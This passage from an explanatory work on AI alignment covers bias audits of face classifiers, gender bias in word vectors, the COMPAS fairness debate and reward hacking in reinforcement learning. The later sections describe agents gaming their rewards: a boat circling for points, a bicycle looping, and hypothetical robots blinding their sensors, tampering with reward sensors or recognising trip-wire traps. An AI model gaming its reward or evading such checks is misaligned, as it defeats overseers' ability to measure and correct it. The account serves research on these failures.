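An error rate of about a third is very poor for a commercial product, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photo quality could explain the results, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. They repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses and included people of many skin types. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits involved darker-skinned women.

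These results are stronger evidence of the gap than of its cause. None of the companies had disclosed its training data, so outsiders could not check who was missing from it. Skin colour alone cannot fully explain the gap, because Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter ones. A product that tended to label darker faces "male" would produce such figures. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that the training data may have contained too few examples of the face shapes, or the ways of presenting as a woman, that were common among the women in their sample.

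The gap shrank quickly after the first audit. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). On darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had fallen to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4.1% and IBM's to 17.0%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Microsoft, Face++ and IBM could have tuned their products to a test they knew about, so the products may have improved less on other faces. Still, the comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity reduced errors more than general progress in the technology did.

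Face recognition, which decides whether two pictures show the same person, is a different task from guessing someone's sex, and its errors can lead the police to the wrong person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms for a December 2019 report. In one-to-one matching, many of them wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Some algorithms from Asian developers had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which fits the explanation that systems do best on the groups their developers had pictures of. The software tested is now several generations old, and error rates vary too much between products for a single number to describe the technology.

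These systems were mostly like the parcel robot with the weak gripper. They could not do the task for some of the people they served, and better data helped. The objective made this weakness easy to miss, because a company that cared only about average error had little reason to look for it.

### How word2vec turns words into numbers

Words are a harder case because the data was plentiful and the system learned it well. A computer can store "cat" and "dog" as entries 5,012 and 7,340 in a vocabulary, but those numbers don't show that the words have anything in common. Researchers had long tried to replace them with word vectors, lists of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses get similar lists. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a way to do this with much less computation. The Google team's software became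 known as word2vec.

The program learns its vectors by predicting words in text. In one version, it averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four after it, then predicts the missing word. In the other, it predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. After each prediction, it adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right answer more probable. "Doctor" and "physician" appear near the same words, so these adjustments move their vectors closer together. Mikolov and his colleagues could train good vectors on 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Google later released a set it had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

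The vectors also support a kind of arithmetic. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result very close to "queen". People usually credit word2vec with this result, but the paper found it in an older and slower type of network.

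A toy version needs only two numbers per word. Suppose the first happens to track royalty and the second femininity:

| Word | Royalty | Femininity |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 1 |
| woman | 1 | 2 |
| king | 5 | 1 |
| queen | 5 | 3.4 |
| bread | 0 | 1.5 |

King minus man plus woman is (5 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 2), or (5, 2). The program excludes the three words in the question and finds the nearest remaining word. Queen is 1.4 away and bread is about 5 away, so the answer is queen. The procedure is the same with real vectors, except that their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings and the program compares angles instead of distances.

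The program learned the concepts of monarchy and sex only by predicting words. In the same way, it learned everything else that affected which words journalists put near each other.

### Subtracting a stereotype

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from the result of solving one of these puzzles with Google's news vectors. The paper also lists the occupations closest to "she", starting with homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those closest to "he", starting with maestro, skipper and protégé.

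To find out how common such associations were, they had a program generate the 150 word pairs that best matched the difference between "she" and "he". Ten American crd-workers judged each pair. At least half of them considered 29 of the pairs (19%) stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, and 72 appropriate, such as queen and king.

Bolukbasi and colleagues worried about the effects of using the vectors in other software. They imagined a search engine ranking computer science students' web pages that were identical except for the name. If the vectors put computing terms nearer to "John" than to "Mary", John's page would rank higher, so a slight association in old news stories would make a woman harder to find.

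Their correction has four steps:

1. Find the gender direction. Take ten pairs such as she and he, woman and man, or Mary and John, and subtract one vector from the other in each. The differences are not quite parallel, so use a standard statistical method to find the one direction that accounts for most of their variation.
2. List the words that have a gender by definition, such as "sister". The researchers took 218 from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find the others, for a total of 6,449. They treated every other word as neutral.
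3. Remove the gender component of each neutral word, then stretch what remains back to its original length.
4. Adjust pairs such as grandmother and grandfather so that they differ only along the gender direction and lie equally far to either side. "Babysit" is then as close to one as to the other.

In a simplified example, each word is a pair of numbers, the second of which is its gender component. "Nurse" is (0.8, 0.6), "she" is (0.6, 0.8) and "he" is (0.6, −0.8). The similarity of two words is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers, so "nurse" scores 0.96 with "she" and 0 with "he". Removing the gender component from "nurse" leaves (0.8, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled back to its original length. "Nurse" then scores 0.6 with both "she" and "he".

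After the correction, crowd-workers considered only 6% of the top 150 pairs stereotyped. The answer to the puzzle "he is to doctor as she is to what" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The corrected vectors did about as well as the originals on three standard tests of quality.

### What the correction missed

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg argued that the correction had mostly hidden the bias. They took the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" in the original vectors and the 500 that leaned most towards "she", excluding words on the researchers' list of gendered terms. A program then sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by similarity alone. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction and about 50% by chance. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words correctly predicted the leanings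 of 4,000 others 88.9% of the time, down from 98.3% before the correction.

The correction changed how each word related to "he" and "she" but left most distances between other words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screened job applications could learn from past decisions to mark down applications containing one of those words, and then mark down those containing its neighbours, without using the gender direction.

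Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this kind of indirect association. In their example, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and the correction moved it down the list. They had no good way to measure the effect across the whole vocabulary, so they relied on the gender direction, which they could measure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, because a word's component along that direction was a reasonable indicator of bias until the researchers set it to zero, and it indicated very little afterwards.

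Some of the pattern that remained in Gonen and Goldberg's figures may not have been prejudice. Their most female-leaning words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and vectors that no longer connected these with women would have lost part of the words' meaning. No formula separates such knowledge from the association between women and housework, so somebody has to decide word by word which associations are prejudice.

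### What the analogies exaggerated

A second criticism concerned the famous analogies. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual programs exclude the words in the question from the possible answers. When someone asks "man is to doctor as woman is to what", the program cannot answer "doctor", even if that word's vector is the closest match. Mikolov and colleagues had mentioned this exclusion in 2013, but few people who repeated the analogies seem to have known about it.

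The restriction had made the advance look more impressive and the failure look worse. When Nissim and colleagues removed it, the answer to that question became "doctor", and the answer to the one about the computer programmer became "computer programmer". Accuracy on the original analogy test fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the program gave back one of the words in the question, so that man was to king as woman was to king. The toy example has the same flaw, since king is 1 away from the point (5, 2) and queen is 1.4 away.

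They also found that people who look for bias in this way can find almost anything. In one paper, the researchers accidentally typed their question backwards. They still found an answer further down the list that seemed to confirm a racial stereotype, although their actual result pointed the opposite way.

The 19% figure has a related weakness, because the formula behind those 150 pairs excludes any pair that repeats a word, such as "doctor" and "doctor". The fall from 19% to 6% is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same restriction applied before and after the correction.

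Nissim and colleagues stated that word vectors do contain human biases, and a 2017 study by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan provides better evidence for this. They compared how strongly the vectors linked each occupation to women with the share of its workers who were women. The two were correlated, so the vectors reflected facts about the labour market as well as how journalists write.

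### What the designers wanted

The objective of word2vec was to predict words from their neighbours, and the vectors were good by that standard. Whether they were misaligned depends on their intended use. In 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues used word vectors to trace a century of gender and ethnic stereotypes, so the bias was what they were measuring. The same bias was a defect for a search engine that ranks students. Google released the vectors as a general-purpose component, so their designers had no single use in mind and could not have written an objective that suited every use.

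Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the objection that people should correct society rather than the vectors. They replied that software should at least not amplify society's biases, and recommended using the corrected vectors when in doubt. Their recommendation seems right for ranking job applicants, because an accurate record of who held a job in the past is a poor guide to who should get it next. More text or a better algorithm would not help much, for the same reason as with Amazon's hiring tool.

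### The same stereotypes in language models

Developers have since replaced word2vec with language models, which they also train to predict words but then refine with RLHF and similar methods. This refinement makes a model much less likely to state a stereotype when asked about it directly. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, for biased associations that remained. They adapted a psychological test, giving a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asking it to write one of them next to each word in a list of home and career words. The models tended to give Julia the home words and Ben the career words, and they showed similar patterns for race, religion and health.

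This resembles what Gonen and Goldberg found, although the method of correction was completely different. In both cases, the developers removed the association from the places they had checked, and researchers then found it elsewhere. Christian and his colleagues' study of reward models suggests that the second stage of training can add biases of its own. But assigning names to words is an artificial task, and most of the models Bai tested are now obsolete, so we can infer little from Bai's result about how often a current chatbot treats a real Julia and a real Ben differently.

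*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) tests a model's own judgement separately from its opinion of other people's judgements. One prompt states that a man and a woman each recently performed surgery, and asks whether the man is more, less or equally likely to be a doctor. Another describes a person who said the woman was less likely to be a doctor, and asks the model to rate the statement's accuracy and fairness. A model would be hypocritical if it made this judgement itself but condemned the person for making it.

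It is not obvious which answer a developer should want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of men and 1% of women are doctors, that a tenth of doctors operated last week, and that one in 100,000 other people did too. Among a million men, about 2,000 doctors and 10 others operated, so a man who operated has a 99.5% probability of being a doctor. Among a million women, about 1,000 doctors and 10 others operated, so the probability is 99.0%. The man is therefore more likely to be a doctor by half a percentage point, but most people would consider "equally likely" the decent reply. More training text could make the model's estimate of this difference more precise, but the developer would still have to decide whether the model should mention it.

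## A criminal risk score and two meanings of fairness

American courts use COMPAS, a score produced by the company Northpointe, to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. No breakthrough preceded the controversy over COMPAS. The score dates from 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), which describes research that matched the score's accuracy using only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions. Brian Christian still counted COMPAS as evidence that fairness and safety are one project. It is an awkward example for him because its critics and defenders could both cite correct figures but disagreed about what a fair score would do.

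### What the score was for

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software that compares facts from a defendant's criminal file and an interview with data on other people. It then rates, from 1 to 10, the defendant's risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general, and of reoffending violently. A separate part of the report covers needs such as housing, work and treatment for addiction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) explains that Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Probation and parole departments used such tools first, and judges later began to consult them at sentencing.

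Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks. The report to the judge included a warning against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

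Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe kept its method secret, so he could not check the score's accuracy. An expert witness testified that the court did not know whether the software compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016 because the judge had other reasons for it and had said he would have imposed it without the score. Judges in the state may use a score to decide whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but not to decide whether that person goes to prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The two decisions are hard to separate, because a defendant who cannot be supervised safely in the community will probably go to prison.

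The court also required warnings on the scores and cited an investigation published a few weeks earlier, as ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) noted.

### What ProPublica counted

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, had published that investigation in May. Its main article, *Machine Bias*, contrasted two people from Broward County, Florida. The software had rated Brisha Borden, who is Black, high risk, but two years later she had no new charges. It had rated Vernon Prater, who is white, low risk, but he was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

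Two cases prove little, so the reporters also analysed the county's records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because Broward mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release. They matched names and birth dates to criminal records, with an error rate of about 4% in a sample they checked. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, apart from minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treated any score above 4 as "higher risk". For 7,214 people they had enough follow-up to compare the ratings with what happened:

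| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher score, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white defendants who were not arrested again to have a higher score. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, the ratio rose to three to one.

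*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the proportion of people in the sample who had a new arrest, but it hardly affected the error rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only among people with no new arrest and the false negative rate only among people with one.

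COMPAS is not the only tool to show this pattern. *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) describes an experimental tool that its developers tested on data from New York City defendants but never used in court. Its overall accuracy was about the same across racial and ethnic groups, but it was more likely to misclassify Black defendants as high-risk.

### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a score does not know who will reoffend, so on this view the score is fair if it indicates the same risk for Black and white defendants. COMPAS did well by that standard. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, according to ProPublica's own figures.

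Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this kind of fairness can produce the unequal errors ProPublica found. Her result uses only four quantities for each group. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

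In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend. The score misses some of them, so the number it labels correctly as high-risk is *pN*(1 − FNR). For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones; if the PPV is 60%, for instance, there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

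FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only the first term can differ between them, and it is larger for the group with more reoffending. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Others labelled high-risk | 200 | 120 |
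| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

Northpointe could defend this score by pointing out that a high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group. ProPublica could object that members of group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get the label as those in group B.

A county might try to satisfy both meanings of fairness by raising group B's false positive rate to 40%. It would then label 280 non-reoffenders in B high-risk. If it still flagged 180 reoffenders, the PPV in B would fall to 39%, and a judge would have reason to take B's labels less seriously than A's. To keep the PPV at 60%, the county would have to flag 420 reoffenders, but B has only 300. It could instead lower A's false positive rate to 17%, but to keep the PPV at 60% it could flag only about 129 of A's 500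 reoffenders.

In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so at any cutoff where the PPVs matched, the error rates had to differ. Meeting Northpointe's standard more closely could even have widened the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica complained about. If the PPV for white defendants had matched the 63% for Black defendants, with the same false negative rate, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been about 20%, further below the rate for Black defendants.

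Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. Their first condition was that, in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also required that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and that the same hold for people who do not. A score can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can approximately meet them only if one of those cases approximately holds. The proof applies however the score is produced, so a county would face the same conflict if it replaced the software with a judge's own estimates.

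### How well anyone can predict

Perfect prediction would end the argument, but COMPAS was far from perfect. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, compared it with 400 people recruited online. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, giving their age, sex and criminal history, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Individual participants averaged about 62% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS and 67.0% for the participants' pooled answers.

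The participants' predictions also showed a racial disparity like the software's, even when the descriptions omitted race. IEEE Spectrum's *Court software no better than Mechanical Turk at predicting repeat crime* reports that Black defendants in the data had an average of 4.95 prior crimes and white defendants 2.59. This difference probably explains the disparity, because anyone who predicts from criminal records will pick it up.

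Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, objected to the study's description of COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* said that most of those items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. The more serious objection, from Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, was that the participants saw only facts relevant to risk and learned after every answer whether they had been right. A judge has to sort through irrelevant material and rarely finds out what happened to a defendant.

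*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested this objection. Under conditions similar to the original ones, people again did about as well as COMPAS. When the task was to predict a new arrest for violent crime, which occurred in only 11% of cases, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback, but only 60% without it because they kept overestimating the risk. But predicting no new arrest in every case would also have been right 89% of the time.

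Ranking people by risk is a fairer test. Using one state's data, Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions of offenders and no feedback. The half of offenders that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for the riskiest half according to a rival commercial tool. Dressel and Farid's result therefore seems to hold for a narrow task, and is a poor reason to think that unaided judges would do as well as a risk score.

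Lawyers and researchers are still arguing about it. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* responds to commentators who cite Dressel and Farid's study as evidence against such instruments. It argues that a valid assessment can correct the natural but mistaken belief that people who have recently been violent will probably be violent again.

Courts still use risk scores despite the criticism. *Algorithmic fairness*, a paper on regulation, says that judges and parole boards have relied on them increasingly over the past decade. It also says that COMPAS's errors led to more white reoffenders receiving lighter sentences or parole. ProPublica's data cannot support that claim, because the reporters discarded scores from the parole stage and compared predictions with arrests, not with judges' decisions. The scores in ProPublica's data are also more than a decade old, so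 the exact error rates may not apply to the tools in use today.

### Deciding which errors matter

Better prediction would reduce the conflict. If the score in the invented example had a PPV of 90% and missed only 10% of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be 10% in group A and 4% in group B, narrowing the gap from 23 percentage points to 6. But the software, the pooled guesses of untrained people and a formula using two facts all reached about the same accuracy in Broward, which suggests that the records contain little more information that would improve predictions. The gap in the face-classification audits shrank after companies improved their products, but a developer of risk scores still has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

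The right choice depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which they receive longer sentences. If those sentences were 24 months longer, ProPublica's false positive rates would imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend serve an average of about five months more than white defendants who would not. If a high score instead led to drug treatment or help with housing, as COMPAS's original purpose suggests, a false negative could be the worse mistake. White defendants who went on to reoffend would then miss out on help more often than Black defendants who did.

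Sex raises a similar difficulty. Loomis complained that COMPAS took his sex into account, which he considered improper in sentencing. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward did not use it, and ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high scores there reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men with high scores. Ignoring sex would give men and women with otherwise identical records the same score, but it would also overstate the danger that many women pose.

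All these figures count arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes. Dressel and Farid noted that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for everyone will overstate those residents' risk of committing crimes. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, since some of the people it counted as false positives may have committed crimes without being caught.

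## The boat that won points without finishing the race

A video game keeps an exact score that a computer can read at any moment, whereas a court that wants to predict crimes has to use arrests as a substitute. This is one reason games suited researchers in reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards. Some of the field's best-known advances and its best-known failure came from games.

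### Learning from a score

In December 2013, a year after AlexNet, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues) described a neural network that had learned to play seven Atari games. The DeepMind team gave it the screen's pixels, changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and a list of possible joystick moves. They didn't tell it the rules, and they used the same network design for every game.

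The agent learned by repeating a short cycle:

1. The network takes in the last four frames and estimates, for each possible move, how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it makes that move and plays well afterwards.
2. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes makes a random one in case it turns out better. Early in training nearly all its moves are random, and later about one in ten.
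3. The game returns a new screen and a reward, which is the change in the score.
4. The computer adds this reward to the network's estimate for the best move on the new screen, after multiplying that estimate by a discount γ slightly below 1. It then adjusts the network so that its estimate for the first move comes closer to the sum.

The fourth step lets the agent learn from rewards that arrive late. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Sliding the paddle into position earns nothing, but it leads to the move that returns the ball. If γ is 0.9 and the network already estimates a reward of 1 for returning the ball, the estimate for sliding the paddle rises towards 0 + 0.9 × 1, or 0.9. The estimate for the move before that rises towards 0.81. After enough games, the estimates include points that are many moves away.

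The agent averaged 168 points in Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player, and it also beat the expert in Pong and Enduro. But it scored only 1,705 in the submarine game Seaquest, where the human scored 28,010. Mnih and colleagues thought the games it played worst required longer-term strategies. Their expert had practised each game for only about two hours, so the victories were less impressive than they sound. The advance was a single method that could learn such different games from the screen alone. DeepMind extended it to 49 games in a 2015 article in *Nature*, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes a 2020 system that succeeded in 57.

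Games suit this method because the computer can calculate the reward without human help, and the agent can lose thousands of times without breaking anything. The trainer doesn't need to know how to play well. Jette Randløv, a Danish doctoral student, made this point long before the Atari work in Randløv (1998), *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). She wrote that someone who knew only the rules of chess could in principle train a chess player by rewarding wins and punishing losses. She cited as a success Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which had played more than a million games against itself. It handled one opening position differently from the experts, and a later calculation of the odds showed that the program's way was better.

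DeepMind's AlphaGo did something similar in a public match in March 2016, when it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on who won. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the experts watching, but some of its other moves looked lazy. A University of Illinois lecture on reward hacking quotes the Go professional An Younggil, who suggested that such a move might be "a declaration of victory". AlphaGo gained nothing by winning by a wider margin, so it could give up points to make a win safer, which was consistent with DeepMind's goal of winning.

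### Three targets in a lagoon

The reward was less suitable in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that OpenAI used to test its agents. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, December 2016) explains that most people understand the aim as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

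The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

This is misalignment, as with the parcel robot scored on speed, because a more skilful agent would only have circled more efficiently. OpenAI's researchers could see the problem as soon as they watched the boat. If they had looked only at the score, the agent would have seemed better at racing than people.

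The game's designers had not necessarily made a mistake. They designed the points for people who already knew what a race was, and among those players a high score probably did go with good racing. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) uses the boat to introduce a definition of reward hacking based on this idea. A proxy correlates with the true objective within some ordinary range of behaviour, and an agent hacks it by leaving that range and doing worse at the true objective. Laidlaw's remedy is to reward the agent for the proxy while keeping it close to ordinary behaviour. That would probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon, but it could also discourage moves like AlphaGo's 37th, which were good because people did not play them.

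Clark and Amodei suggested similar remedies. An agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race, or people could judge its performance. It could also learn from many other racing games that finishing usually matters. But they warned that an agent that had learned from games with small penalties for leaving the road might also leave it where the stakes were higher.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

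An agent riding a simulated bicycle had failed in much the same way in 1998, so the failure did not depend on the Atari breakthrough. The agent could turn the handlebars and lean. Randløv and her supervisor, Preben Alstrøm, of the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, first taught it to balance by punishing it whenever it fell. According to Randløv, it needed about 500 falls on average to learn this.

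In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. A beginner that moves at random will almost never reach such a goal, so it has nothing to learn from. They therefore added small rewards along the way, a method called reward shaping. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

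*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), shows why with a simplified lap. The bicycle passes through four positions on its way to the goal. It loses 1 point for each move between them, to encourage haste, and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move between positions towards the goal. In a lap of three moves forward and three back, the agent now earns 2 points for each forward move and still loses 1 for each move back. It gains 6, loses 3 and returns to where it started with a net gain of 3.

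The agent can repeat this lap any number of times. Riding straight to the goal earns 106 points, riding one lap first earns 109, and riding ten laps first earns 136. The 100 points at the goal never make it worth finishing sooner, because the agent can always collect more points first.

### A bonus that cancels out

The obvious repair is to charge for moving away what the designer pays for moving closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. The third of them is the same Stuart Russell who later warned about omitted variables. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher in more promising situations. When the agent moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′, it receives an added reward of

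γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the same discount as before. In Klassen's version of the lap, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. If γ is 1, a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, as before, but a move back now brings a penalty of 3.

| Total reward | No bonus | Bonus for approaching only | Difference in potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three moves towards the goal | −3 | 6 | 6 |
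| Three moves back | −3 | −3 | −12 |
| Whole lap | −6 | 3 | −6 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One lap, then the goal | 91 | 109 | 100 |

With the new bonus, a lap lowers the agent's total reward by 6, the same as with no bonus, so the agent does best by riding straight to the goal.

The method works for any route because the potentials in the middle cancel. Over two moves, from *s*₀ to *s*₁ to *s*₂, the bonuses are worth

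[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = γ²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀)

The second bonus has an extra γ in front because it arrives one move later. Φ(*s*₁) cancels out, and on a longer route so does every other potential between the start and the end. If γ is 0.9, the six bonuses on the lap are 2.7, 2.4, 2.1, −3.6, −3.3 and −3, and their discounted sum is still 0.

The bonuses therefore change the value of every strategy from a given starting point by the same amount, so the best strategy remains the best. They can still help the agent learn, because they give it feedback on its progress at each move. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the true value of each situation, but a designer who knew that would hardly need to train the agent, so in practice designers have to use a rough estimate, such as the distance to the goal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added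 reward can make a worse strategy look best unless the designer knows more about the world in which the agent acts.

Bicycle simulations have since improved. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) reports agents that can follow slaloms, lane changes and, this time by design, full circles.

The theorem guarantees that the added rewards won't change the best strategy, even if the original reward favors the wrong one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three targets in the lagoon is worth 10 points, so a lap earns 30. If a designer added a potential that rises along the racecourse, the added rewards would cancel over a full lap of the lagoon. The boat would still earn 30 points a lap, and circling would still be the best strategy. The formula could fix the bicycle's bad hint because the underlying goal was sound, but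 it could not fix the reward for OpenAI's boat, because the goal itself was wrong.

Accounts of the boat race sometimes blur this difference. OpenAI, which ran the experiment, described the points for hitting targets as the game's own score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind article, describes them as a shaping reward, added to help the agent finish. If so, the formula could have helped.

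### From anecdotes to a research problem

Six months before the boat-race article, Amodei and five other researchers, at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, had tried to turn such cases into a research programme. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. They thought that arguments about superintelligence often became needlessly speculative, and that researchers could study the same difficulties in ordinary machine learning. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

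- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and people are too busy to answer a question about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
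- **Distributional shift.** It uses habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The vase is another example of Russell's omitted variable, and the last problem is closer to the Google photo error. The list therefore gives some support to Christian's view that fairness and safety belong to one project. The five problems still need different remedies, though. For example, improving the robot's reward won't give it information about what a factory is like.

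Amodei and colleagues also looked for causes that different cases of reward hacking might share. One is that the robot cannot observe cleanliness directly, only what its camera shows. Another is Goodhart's law. Offices that use more bleach may usually be cleaner, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. An agent that acts in the physical world might even tamper with the sensor that calculates its reward.

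They proposed several defences and admitted that each had gaps. A cap on the reward would limit the gain from an extreme strategy, but the robot could still reach the cap with its eyes closed. Designers could plant a loophole as a trip wire and stop any agent that used it, but a capable enough agent might recognise the trap.

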